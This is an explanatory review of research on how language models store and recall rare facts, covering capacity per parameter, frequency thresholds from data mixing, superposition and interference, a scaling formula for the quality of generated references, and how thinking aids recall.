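A model trained on a thousand copies of one S5 datasheet might therefore encode a fact but be unable to give it when asked. Text about other subjects can help. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 other people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more realistic biographies, written by a language model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The extra text had to be similar in form, and a general collection of books and Wikipedia articles didn't work. By analogy, a model might answer better about a controller with a single manual if it also trained on similar manuals for many well-documented controllers, so a topic with little training text won't necessarily get poor answers.

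Questions in the pre-training text also help. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pre-training, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography with fixed wording. Real training text includes many questions and answers from forums, so fixed wording is probably less of a problem for ordinary chatbots than the 9.7% suggests.

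### How many facts fit

A model has a finite number of parameters, so even unlimited repetition can't make it encode everything. The amount of information it has to encode is usually measured in bits. A fact with N equally likely values takes log₂ N bits, so a birth city chosen from 200 cities takes 7.6 bits. A complete invented biography takes about 47.6 bits, not counting the person's name.

In a later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models with one million to 500 million parameters on biographies alone. They used the models' losses to estimate how many bits each had stored. The models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures per fact, and about 1 bit per parameter with 100. At those rates, a model with 100 million parameters could hold roughly four million biographies after 1,000 exposures each, but only about two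 million after 100. The models' depth and width barely affected the result. Rounding the trained models' parameters to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

They estimate that a model with seven billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks together. Li cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for similar models, and another that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Some current models have more than a trillion parameters. But a chatbot also uses its parameters for grammar, code, reasoning and much else, so the number of facts it can store also depends on how training divides the capacity among these uses.

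### When facts compete for capacity

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, answer this for an ideal learner, which uses a fixed capacity to make its average loss as low as possible. They start with text containing unrelated facts that are all equally frequent, and prove that the lowest achievable loss is

F(M) = C + p × max(H_tot − M, 0)

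- M is the learner's capacity, in bits.
- H_tot is the number of bits needed to store all the facts. For 1,000 facts with 256 equally likely answers each, it is 1,000 × 8 = 8,000.
- p is the exposure frequency, or the chance that a randomly chosen prediction in the text depends on one given fact.
- C is the loss that would remain even with unlimited capacity, for example because nobody can predict every choice of words.
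- F(M) is the lowest expected loss, here using logarithms to base 2.

The expression max(H_tot − M, 0) is the number of bits that don't fit, or zero if everything fits. Each additional bit stored lowers the loss by p, whichever fact it belongs to. The loss therefore falls linearly as capacity grows, with no threshold.

The result changes when some facts are more common than others. Suppose a text contains 1,000 facts about phones and 1,000 about controllers, and each fact takes 8 bits to store. Out of every million predictions, 90 depend on each phone fact and 10 on each controller fact. Storing one bit of a phone fact therefore lowers the loss by 0.00009, compared with 0.00001 for a controller fact. The ideal learner should store all the phone facts before any controller facts.

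| Capacity in bits | Phone facts stored | Controller facts stored | Loss above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 500 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 0.06 |
| 16,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Dividing 10,000 bits equally between the two classes would leave a loss of 0.30, five times the loss in the table. Training twice as long would double the model's exposures to every controller fact, but the table wouldn't change because phone facts would still be nine times as frequent.

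In the case that Gu and colleagues study, the rare facts compete with ordinary web text. The facts make up a share r of the training text and the web text makes up the rest. The first bits of capacity used for web text lower the loss a lot, since they cover common words and grammar, but each further bit helps less. The ideal learner starts to store the facts only when

r × p > (1 − r) × (the fall in web-text loss from one more bit)

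where p is now a fact's frequency within its own share. Gu and colleagues prove that the learner stores none of the facts below one capacity and all of them above a larger one. If the loss on web text follows a power law, as it roughly does in practice, the minimum frequency a fact needs in the whole corpus is

f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

where α describes how quickly the web-text loss falls as capacity grows. The proof assumes that the facts and the web text have no information in common, and that training has gone as far as it can. Real training meets neither condition exactly, and noise from other updates may also keep a model from learning a rare fact.

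### The measured thresholds

Gu and colleagues also ran the experiment, mixing biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and training models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. When biographies made up 25% of the text, the models completed only 0.8% of the facts, barely more than they would have by guessing. They completed 7.3% when the share was 30%, 40.4% when it was 40%, and 58.1% when it was 45%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained with four times as many biographies, completed almost none of the facts at shares up to 30%, but 80% of them at a 40% share.

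Much longer training didn't remove the threshold. Gu and colleagues kept biographies at 20% of the training text and extended the small model's training to 512 billion tokens. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy remained near zero. Yet when Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on biographies alone, 1,000 exposures were enough to fill its capacity. Evidently, the number of exposures is a poor guide to whether a model will learn a fact unless one also knows how much other text the model had to learn.

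Exposures per billion tokens are a better measure. At the 20% share, each biography appeared about 6 times per billion tokens, and at 40% about 12 times. Lu and Zhang's somewhat smaller model learned most of its facts between 10 and 100 exposures in one billion tokens. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but their thresholds for very small models are roughly similar.

To test the predicted formula, Gu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on biographies that appeared at widely varying frequencies. For each model, they recorded the frequency at which accuracy first dropped below 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152, fairly close to the 1.283 that their theory predicted from the web-text loss. The measured exponent implies that a model ten times as large could learn facts roughly 14 times as rare.

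The pattern was similar in three families of openly released models, Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, where larger models could answer PopQA questions about less popular subjects. This result is only a correlation, and it relies on Wikipedia page views, which are a poor proxy for how often rare subjects appear in the training text.

A real topic is unlikely to show one sudden jump like the one in the biographies, because its facts vary in frequency and difficulty. A model might well learn that STEP 5 is used to program the S5, a fact many texts mention, but none of the controller's fault codes. Gu and colleagues expect the threshold to apply to individual facts even where accuracy on the whole topic rises smoothly.

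### How developers change the number of useful exposures

Before training, developers filter out pages, remove duplicates and sometimes rewrite what is left. All three steps change how often a fact appears and how much each exposure helps the model learn it.

Filtering out some of the training text can make the remaining facts much easier to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million extra people, most of whom the model saw once or not at all. The amount it stored about the other people, who still had 100 exposures each, fell by a factor of about 20. With 1,000 exposures each, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. When the extra text repeated biographies of just 1,000 people, it did no harm. Extra text therefore seems to do the most harm when its facts rarely recur.

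But no one designing a filter can predict every fact that users will need. Allen-Zhu and Li's example of information that may not be useful to learn is "the serial number of a random product", which an engineer repairing an old machine might well want. If a filter removes the only pages that contain a fact, the model gets no exposures to it. A gentler method is to label good sources. Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography cut the loss in stored facts from 20-fold to twofold, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a website's name could serve the same purpose in real corpora.

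Removing duplicates reduces the number of times a model sees a fact, but probably hurts recall less than the drop in exposures would imply. Models forget a fact faster when it is repeated in identical passages than in reworded ones, and repeating one wording does little for recall. Chang and colleagues suggest this faster forgetting as a reason why models trained on deduplicated text perform better, though they didn't compare such models directly. Deduplication could still hurt recall of a niche fact if nearly all its exposures were copies of the same manual page.

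Rewriting a text gives a model both more exposures to a fact and more variety in how it is worded. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, 1,000 different versions of a biography took up no more of a model's capacity than 1,000 copies, and perhaps slightly less. Gu and colleagues condensed real Wikipedia biographies into short entries with a name, birth date and occupation, and added these to the originals without increasing the total share of biographical text. When the entries were 30% as long as the originals, a model learned about 20 times as many facts.

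Even discarding some facts from the training text can help a model learn. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on text that was 20% biographies. With 1.28 million different biographies, the model completed 0.4% of the facts. When they kept a random half of the biographies but the same 20% share, each remaining biography appeared twice as often, and accuracy rose to 37.5%. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies, each one was still too rare, and accuracy was 1.2%. These methods favour some facts at the expense of others. In the phone and controller example, if a developer rewrote the controller manuals until each fact affected 100 predictions per million, an ideal learner with 8,000 bits would store every controller fact and no phone facts.

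Exposures in another language may count for very little. Gaber and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model on English and Arabic and found that an exposure in one language counted, on average, as 0.9% of an exposure in the language of the question. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% in a model with seven billion parameters. When the researchers used two copies of English, each with its own set of tokens, nothing learned from one copy carried over to the other. Tying together half of the model's representation of each matching pair of tokens raised the figure to 82.7%. German text about the S5 would presumably help with an English question more than Arabic text would, because German and English share many tokens, but the researchers didn't test German.

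The precision of the arithmetic used in training also affects how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact. Lu and Zhang trained the same model twice on the same text, once with ordinary 16-bit multiplication and once with a 4-bit format that takes less compute. The 4-bit version needed about 1.5 times as many exposures, although its average loss was only about 2% higher. Two models with the same training corpus and almost the same loss can therefore differ in how well they have learned rare facts.

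### From small models to large ones

The basic process probably works much the same way in large models. Chang and colleagues saw facts accumulate and fade in a real model with seven billion parameters. According to *How do language models learn facts?*, earlier research found that small models trained on synthetic biographies store and use facts in a similar way to large ones. Gu and colleagues also found sudden jumps in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, though they trained these on only one or two billion tokens and used far fewer biographies.

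The thresholds themselves clearly don't transfer to current chatbots. The smallest models needed about ten exposures per billion tokens, which would mean 100,000 exposures in a corpus of ten trillion tokens. A chatbot that needed that many would learn hardly any obscure facts. Extending the measured effect of model size from 70 million parameters to a trillion gives an equally implausible threshold of one or two exposures in the whole corpus, since a fact seen so rarely could fade over trillions of tokens of other text.

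Estimates of a model's size from what it knows are just as imprecise. Gu and colleagues estimated GPT-4's size from how popular a subject had to be, measured in page views, before the model answered reliably. Using their fitted line, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

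## How model size and topic frequency combine

Larger models can learn rarer facts, so extra parameters can partly make up for a shortage of text. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) estimated how many extra parameters make up for a given shortage. They asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and fitted a single formula to the quality of the answers. The result is a correlation, but it comes from models that people use, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Most of the experiments with invented facts used models hundreds or thousands of times smaller.

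### Checking 8,913 references

The topics came in six groups of four, each ordered from broad to narrow. The energy group, for example, consisted of energy, renewable energy, rural electrification and mini-grid electrification. Every model received the same request for ten references on each topic, and the models produced 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested.

References suit this kind of study because a program can check them. A service called SourceVerify searched OpenAlex (a free catalogue of academic works), Google Scholar and other indexes for each reference, then compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record. A matching field scored 1, a partial match somewhat less, an unconfirmed field 0 and a contradicted field −1. The authenticity score is a weighted average of the field scores, with a minimum of 0. The title and identifier have weights of 0.25 each,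 the authors 0.20, and the year and venue 0.15 each. Fields that the model left out don't count.

A reference with the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year and no identifier has an authenticity score of (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60. Another language model, Kimi K2, rated each paper as relevant to the topic (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). Quality is authenticity times relevance, so this reference would score 0.30 if it were partly relevant.

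Human reviewers checked 288 of the references. SourceVerify had accepted no fabricated references but had failed to confirm about one in nine of the real ones. If it misses obscure papers more often than well-known ones, models will look somewhat worse on narrow topics than they are.

### Why stored facts might interfere

Smith and colleagues chose their formula to match a theory about how models store facts. While processing text, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, often a few thousand of them. Each number is one dimension, and a piece of information corresponds roughly to a direction in the resulting space. In three dimensions, only three directions can be at right angles to one another. A model that has to store six facts there must let some of their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the model reads out one fact, it then picks up a little of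 the others as well:

readout = the fact's own signal + its overlaps with other facts

The overlap between two random directions in N dimensions is typically about 1/√N, or 0.02 for 2,500 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Larger models have more dimensions, so each fact suffers less interference from the others. More frequent facts, on the other hand, have a stronger signal of their own. In this theory, a model recalls a fact when its signal exceeds the noise:

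signal strength > 1/√N

If signal strength is proportional to frequency, a model with four times as many usable dimensions can recall facts that are half as common.

To go from single facts to whole topics, Smith and colleagues assume that the facts within a topic follow a version of Zipf's law, in which a few are very common and many are rare. They also assume that each fact becomes somewhat more frequent as the literature on its topic grows. A larger model or a larger literature then lifts more of the topic's facts above the noise. Both effects are power laws, so the formula can add them after taking logarithms. An S-shaped curve keeps the predicted quality between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues say that the theory motivates this curve but doesn't prove it.

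Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) provide some independent evidence for this overlap in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained a very simple network to reconstruct inputs with far more features than the network had dimensions. Depending on a training setting, the network either kept only the most common features or kept nearly all of them with some overlap. When it kept nearly all of them, its loss was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. In four families of real language models, the part of the loss that depended on model size was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions raised to the power 0.91, close to the predicted power of 1.

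But Liu and colleagues measured overlaps between the vectors for individual tokens in the model's output layer, not between facts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that the matching exponents don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied methods that edit one stored fact by changing a model's parameters. They derived how much an edit disturbs any other fact, and the disturbance is zero only if the two facts' internal representations don't overlap. They found overlap in every layer of every model they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, but less of it in larger models. The overlap would help explain why models deteriorate badly after dozens or hundreds of edits.

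Facts with similar wording may interfere with each other more, and a larger model may not reduce this interference. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. Similarly, a model might say that engineers program the S5 with STEP 7, because much more text connects that software with Siemens controllers. Zhang and colleagues trained models on synthetic statements that shared most of their tokens but had different endings, one of them 2 to 100 times as common as the other. The models gave the common ending in place of the rare one more often as this ratio rose and as the models got larger. If larger models simply had less noise, they would make this error less often.

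Gu and colleagues' capacity theory is a rival explanation for why models fail to recall rare facts. Their ideal learner stores common facts and leaves out rare ones, whereas in the interference theory the model stores rare facts too weakly to recall them. Both theories predict that larger models will recall rarer facts, so the reference scores can't show which is right.

### The formula

Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. These models had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters and came from four families: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. The result was:

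quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

- P is the number of parameters in billions.
- S is the number of works in OpenAlex whose title or abstract matches the topic.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the S-shaped curve.

Climate change has about 1.2 million works. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the sum in brackets for this topic is 2.73 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 0.34, which gives a quality of 0.58. The narrowest topic, school dropout prevention in rural areas, has 32 works.

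| Parameters | Predicted quality, climate change | Predicted quality, rural school dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Multiplying the number of works on a topic by ten adds 0.46 to the sum, and so does roughly doubling the number of model parameters, since 10^(0.46/1.48) is 2.05. A tenfold increase in parameters has the same effect as multiplying the number of works by about 1,650. To reach a predicted quality of 0.5, a topic needs about 220,000 works with a 70-billion-parameter model and about 780 with a 405-billion-parameter model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it would need about 240 million, far more than any of the 24 topics has.

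Model size alone accounts for 42.1% of the variance in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and the number of works adds 17.8%. This split depends on which models and topics the researchers chose. With 16 models of similar size, topic frequency would have accounted for a larger share of the variance.

The remaining 40% includes large differences between models of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B only 0.05 (with thinking off). Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61, but the later Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45. How developers train a model evidently matters a great deal, as well as its size.

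Across all 38 models, the median rank correlation between the number of works on a topic and quality was 0.55. Only Grok 3 had a negative correlation, and at −0.04 it was practically zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro's correlation was 0.02, which Smith and colleagues attribute to a ceiling effect. That model's average quality was the highest, at 0.847, which left little room for it to do better on common topics.

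They describe three regimes along the curve. Near the bottom, models fill in a template instead of recalling papers. SourceVerify could confirm only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B. Eight of that model's nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

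Quality rises steadily with model size and topic frequency in the middle of the range, where models often recall a real paper but get some of its details wrong. The share of references that SourceVerify fully verified rose from 30% for Llama 3.1 8B to 63% for the 70B version and 72% for the 405B version. The gains level off near the top. The largest closed models that Smith and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 0.76 and 0.81.

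An S-shaped curve fits the data only slightly better than a straight line, explaining 59.9% of the variance compared with 56.6%. The fit is therefore weak evidence for this particular theory, although it shows that both model size and topic frequency are related to quality.

### How much of the topic effect is frequency?

The number of works on a topic is a rough proxy for topic density. It counts only works that match the topic's name, so it misses papers that belong to a field but don't name the field. By this count, economics has 767,282 works, fewer than climate change.

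A more serious problem is that S also reflects how many papers a model can choose from, since each model could list any ten. Suppose a model had memorized 1% of all papers, regardless of topic. That would include about 12,000 papers on climate change, more than enough for a perfect list, but probably none of the 32 on rural school dropout. The quality of its lists would rise with S even though a paper on the larger topic was no more likely to be memorized. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that S combines the number of facts with how often each one appears, and that their formula can't separate the two.

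Citation counts provide a better test, because they are specific to each paper. If frequency in the training text determines recall, small models should recall mainly famous papers, and larger models should also recall less famous ones. Smith and colleagues found this pattern in the ten models with enough correct references to compare. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model. On average, a model ten times as large recalled papers with less than half as many citations.

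Part of that decline could come from the mix of topics, since larger models succeed more often on narrow topics, where even the leading papers may have few citations. But *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) also found a strong correlation between citations and accuracy within a single model, GPT-4.1. In a set of 100 computer science references, the model reproduced those for papers with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word.

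Neither result shows that frequency causes the difference. Nobody outside the companies can see most of these models' training text, and models of different sizes and generations also differ in their training text. The experiments with invented facts make a causal effect plausible, but they can't confirm the coefficient of 0.46.

The reported standard errors also understate the uncertainty in the fit, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. They are calculated as if all 384 scores were independent, but the scores come from only 16 models and 24 topics, and two of the models are versions of the same 405-billion-parameter Llama. If a model is unusually good at references, all 24 of its scores will be high.

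The formula may not apply to other kinds of facts either. Bibliographies repeat a reference in nearly the same form each time, but explanations of what an S5 fault light means rarely share the same wording. The study also used only English topics and a single prompt.

The lead author, Matthew Smith, also has a conflict of interest because he co-founded SourceVerify, the service that graded the answers, and has a financial interest in it. The other four authors carried out the comparison with human reviewers, and the reported agreement excludes Smith's ratings. The team has released the verified references from the open models so others can check the grading. A simpler score, based only on whether the title belongs to a real paper, gave almost the same fit (60.4% of the variance).

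### Would larger models close the gap?

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change, the fourth most covered of the 24 topics, and 0.43 on rural school dropout, the least covered. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has.

This is a very rough extrapolation. The published coefficients, which are rounded, give about 33 trillion parameters. Changing only the size coefficient by one standard error gives 18 or 66 trillion instead. The largest model in the fit had 405 billion parameters, so 33 trillion is about 80 times larger than anything in the data. The formula's prediction for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the rare topic, 0.56, is also too high. That model uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token, and Smith and colleagues found that models of this type did worse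 than the formula predicts for their total size.

The gap is based on about ten references per topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average over the other 23 topics was about 0.87, and its scores had almost no correlation with the number of works. Its low score on rural school dropout therefore looks more like a problem with one topic that has extremely few works than part of a steady decline as the number of works falls. There may also be too few papers to cite, since a perfect list of ten would need nearly a third of the 32 works that match the topic's name.

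In a separate test of size, Li used short factual questions instead of references. Across 93 open models, a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by an average of 15.9 percentage points, but the gain varied widely depending on how obscure the question was.

| Tier of obscurity | Gain from ten times as many parameters, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 (best known) | 7 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 28 |
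| 4 | 30 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2 |

Most models answer the top-tier questions correctly, while even the largest open models answer very few in the bottom tier. Size makes the most difference in the tiers between. Part of this pattern is built in, because Li sorted the questions by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them. Still, it resembles the S-shaped curve for references. As models grow, their gains should shift from familiar facts to obscure ones, so the gap between popular and long-tail topics may widen before it narrows. The formula predicts that the gap between climate change and rural school dropout grows from 0.22 at 8 billion parameters to 0.47 at 405 billion, then shrinks to 0.35 at 1.6 trillion.

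*From Data to Knowledge* gives clearer evidence about the effect of size, because its researchers trained all their models on the same Wikipedia text. They compared a smaller and a larger version of each of four model designs, ranging from 172 to 432 million parameters. On facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, every larger version did better, by about 3 percentage points on average. On more frequent facts, two of the larger versions did better and two did worse. Extra size seems to help mainly with less frequent facts, at least in models this small.

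Better training methods don't seem to have replaced size as a way to improve factual knowledge so far. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no clear improvement in factual accuracy at a given size. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, models of a given size improved by about 2 percentage points a month. A new small model may therefore reason much better than an old one of the same size without knowing many more obscure facts.

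However, this is an average over many subjects, and a developer can still improve a model's knowledge of one subject without making the model larger. Gu and colleagues did this by repeating each fact more often in the training text. Thinking can also help a model recall some rare facts that it already stores.

Making a model larger can't supply facts that its training text doesn't contain. *LUMOS* tested OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The largest model answered 80–83% correctly when the questions came from its training text, but only 44% when they were about events after the model's release. The second figure is low partly because the researchers kept only questions that all three models had failed in open-ended form. The smallest model scored about 10 points lower still, probably because larger models are better at guessing among the options.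 A larger model might likewise guess more plausible commands in Slang, Goldman Sachs's private language, but it would have no way to identify the real ones if its training text didn't cover them.

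## Rare facts that are stored but hard to recall

A model can get a fact wrong even when the fact was in its training text, either because it never encoded the fact or because it encoded the fact but failed to recall it. Accuracy scores don't distinguish between these causes. Researchers have usually attributed the curve that Kandpal and colleagues found to limited capacity, but failed recall could produce a similar curve, and it could also explain some of the low scores on narrow scholarly topics. Fixing missing knowledge requires more training text or a larger model, whereas a model that failed to recall a fact might get it right if it reasons before answering.

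Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts that a model hasn't stored from facts that it has stored but can't easily recall. Their test set, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked 13 Google and OpenAI models every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, for over four million graded answers. A Gemini model wrote the questions and graded the answers, and a second grader based on GPT-5 gave the same grade 98.2% of the time. The results are correlational, because the researchers didn't control what the models had trained on.

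### Testing storage and recall separately

One of the researchers' examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. To test whether a model encodes such a fact, they give it the opening text of the Wikipedia page, cut off just before the answer, and ask it to continue. Post-training teaches chatbots to answer questions rather than continue documents, so another version of the test replaces the unfinished sentence with a question. They count the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either version are correct. The model has to answer without thinking first, because thinking might let it work out the answer from other facts.

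To test recall, the researchers leave out the passage. Two questions follow the order of the text, such as "Where did Oasis play their first show?" Two more reverse it, such as "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The researchers count a fact as recalled only if the model answers each of these four questions correctly more than half the time. The remaining four of the ten questions are multiple-choice versions of the same four.

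GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third.

Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because passing either of two tests is easier than passing all four. If a model had a 93% chance of passing each recall question, independently of the others, it would fail at least one for about 25% of facts. Results on the same fact are surely not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. A fairer comparison uses only the two forward questions, on which GPT-5 still failed for 17% of the facts it had encoded.

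The passage could also help a model guess, so the researchers tried to choose answers that the text doesn't give away. One passage, about the Scottish band Love and Money, names three founding members and stops before the bassist, Bobby Paterson. A model that had never learned his name would be very unlikely to produce it.

In small models, missing knowledge is the main problem. Gemma 3 with one billion parameters failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. Recall failures became more common as the models grew, peaking at 40% when the models answered without thinking, because a model can only fail to recall a fact it has encoded.

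### Popular and rare pages

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Page views are a poor proxy among obscure subjects, but they work better for separating extremes like these. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were:

| | Popular pages | Rare pages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
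| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Without thinking, the model therefore encoded and recalled about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If it had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones but recalled them no better, the 60% would have risen only to 63%. The difference in recall therefore accounts for about 21 of the 24 percentage points in the gap. The recall gap was also much larger than the encoding gap in nine of the other 12 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma 3 models.

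This pattern fits the interference theory better than the capacity theory. An ideal learner that runs out of capacity doesn't store rare facts at all, so it should also fail the encoding test. If a model stores rare facts weakly, a hundred words of familiar text might provide enough extra signal for it to produce an answer that it can't produce from a short question.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies suggests another reason rare facts are hard to recall. Their models stored facts that appeared in only one wording but could rarely answer questions about them, and rare facts presumably appear in fewer wordings than popular ones. Calderon and colleagues varied the wording of their questions and found no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons, but they didn't count wordings in the training text.

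### Reversed questions

The order of the names in a question had a clearer effect than its wording. Twelve of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when the question reversed the order used in the text. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the forward direction and 74% in reverse. Text about Oasis, for example, usually mentions the band before the Boardwalk club, so next-token prediction teaches a model to produce "Boardwalk" after "Oasis" but does not directly train it to produce "Oasis" after "Boardwalk".

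The disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions, where reversed questions were easier than forward ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. For example, a model asked which band the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again could choose between Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. If it picks the right band but can't name it without the options, it has evidently retained some connection between the band and Paterson. That connection may be weak, though, because it only has to be stronger than the connections to the other three bands.

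An S5 manual might list each fault code followed by its meaning. An engineer who asks what a code means follows that order, while one who describes a fault and asks for its code reverses it. Some texts will probably state the same fact in reverse if the topic is well covered, but there may be no such text if the topic has only one manual.

*LUMOS* reports results for even rarer subjects, using OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public. On four-option questions about subjects whose names appeared exactly once in that text, the seven-billion-parameter model answered 54% correctly and the 32-billion-parameter model 68%, compared with 25% for random guessing. For common names, the scores were 87% and 92%. One mention may therefore be enough for a model to recognise an answer, although some correct choices could be educated guesses, and the count misses passages that refer to the subject by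 a different name.

*LUMOS* also reports that a simple classifier trained on the models' internal values scored 84% on the rare names, and takes this as a sign that the models encode rare facts. But the classifier predicts whether a model's answer is correct, not what the correct answer is. A model could have internal signs of uncertainty about a fact it never stored.

### How thinking helps

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare pages and 11.3 points for popular ones, cutting the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5. For GPT-5, it cut the gap between forward and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. Even with thinking, the strongest models couldn't recall 11–12% of the facts.

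Models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but not recalled directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. So thinking mainly seems to help a model find facts it has stored, though the model may also work out an answer by combining other stored facts.

Models trained to think gave the right answer in a larger share of their attempts when they did so. Calderon and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that thinking helps these models just by making their answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often by luck. By contrast, Gemma 3, which thought only when prompted to, became more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts but less likely to give it nearly every time.

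*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested why thinking helps with such simple questions by replacing the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler. The filler has no useful content, and using the sentence only once helped less, so part of the gain came from the extra computation that the model performs on a longer text.

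With real thinking, accuracy on nearly the same questions was about 28%, so the filler provided most of the gain for a single attempt. But when the researchers allowed up to 100 attempts and counted a question as solved if any answer was right, real thinking did better than filler of any length.

The content of the thinking explains much of that remaining advantage. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model without thinking wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from its thinking, removed the statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking turned off. The model again answered correctly. When they supplied filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. They call this effect factual priming, meaning that recalling related facts makes the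 answer easier to recall.

However, a model can also recall false facts while thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all the facts in the thinking were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a difference remained between attempts at the same question. Thinking may therefore help less when an entire topic has little training text. A model can recall the other kings of Nepal because many sources mention them, but the facts most closely related to an S5 fault code are other S5 fault codes, which are presumably just as hard to recall.

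### When a common association wins

A model can also fail to recall a fact because a more common answer displaces it. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) examines the role of words that often appear together. Zhang and colleagues cite it, along with several other works, as suggesting that models can get trapped in common patterns. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem. When a question contains several conditions, one can overshadow the others, and the model then combines true facts into a false statement.

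Their later example of the famous singer in North Korea shows how this could happen. The question has two conditions, "singer" and "North Korea", but text about North Korea mentions Kim Jong Un far more often than any singer. Suppose a model's prediction is a mixture of what it would predict from the whole question and what it would predict if it ignored the word "singer". (The figures are invented, and real models don't mix predictions this neatly.)

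| Basis of the prediction | Probability of Kim Jong Un | Probability of a real singer |
|---|---|---|
| Question without "singer" | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Whole question | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Mixture, 70% without "singer" and 30% whole question | 0.43 | 0.22 |

The model answers "Kim Jong Un", although it would have named a singer if it had used the whole question. With equal weights, the singer would win by 0.36 to 0.31. A small change in how the model processes the question can therefore determine whether it recalls the rarer fact.

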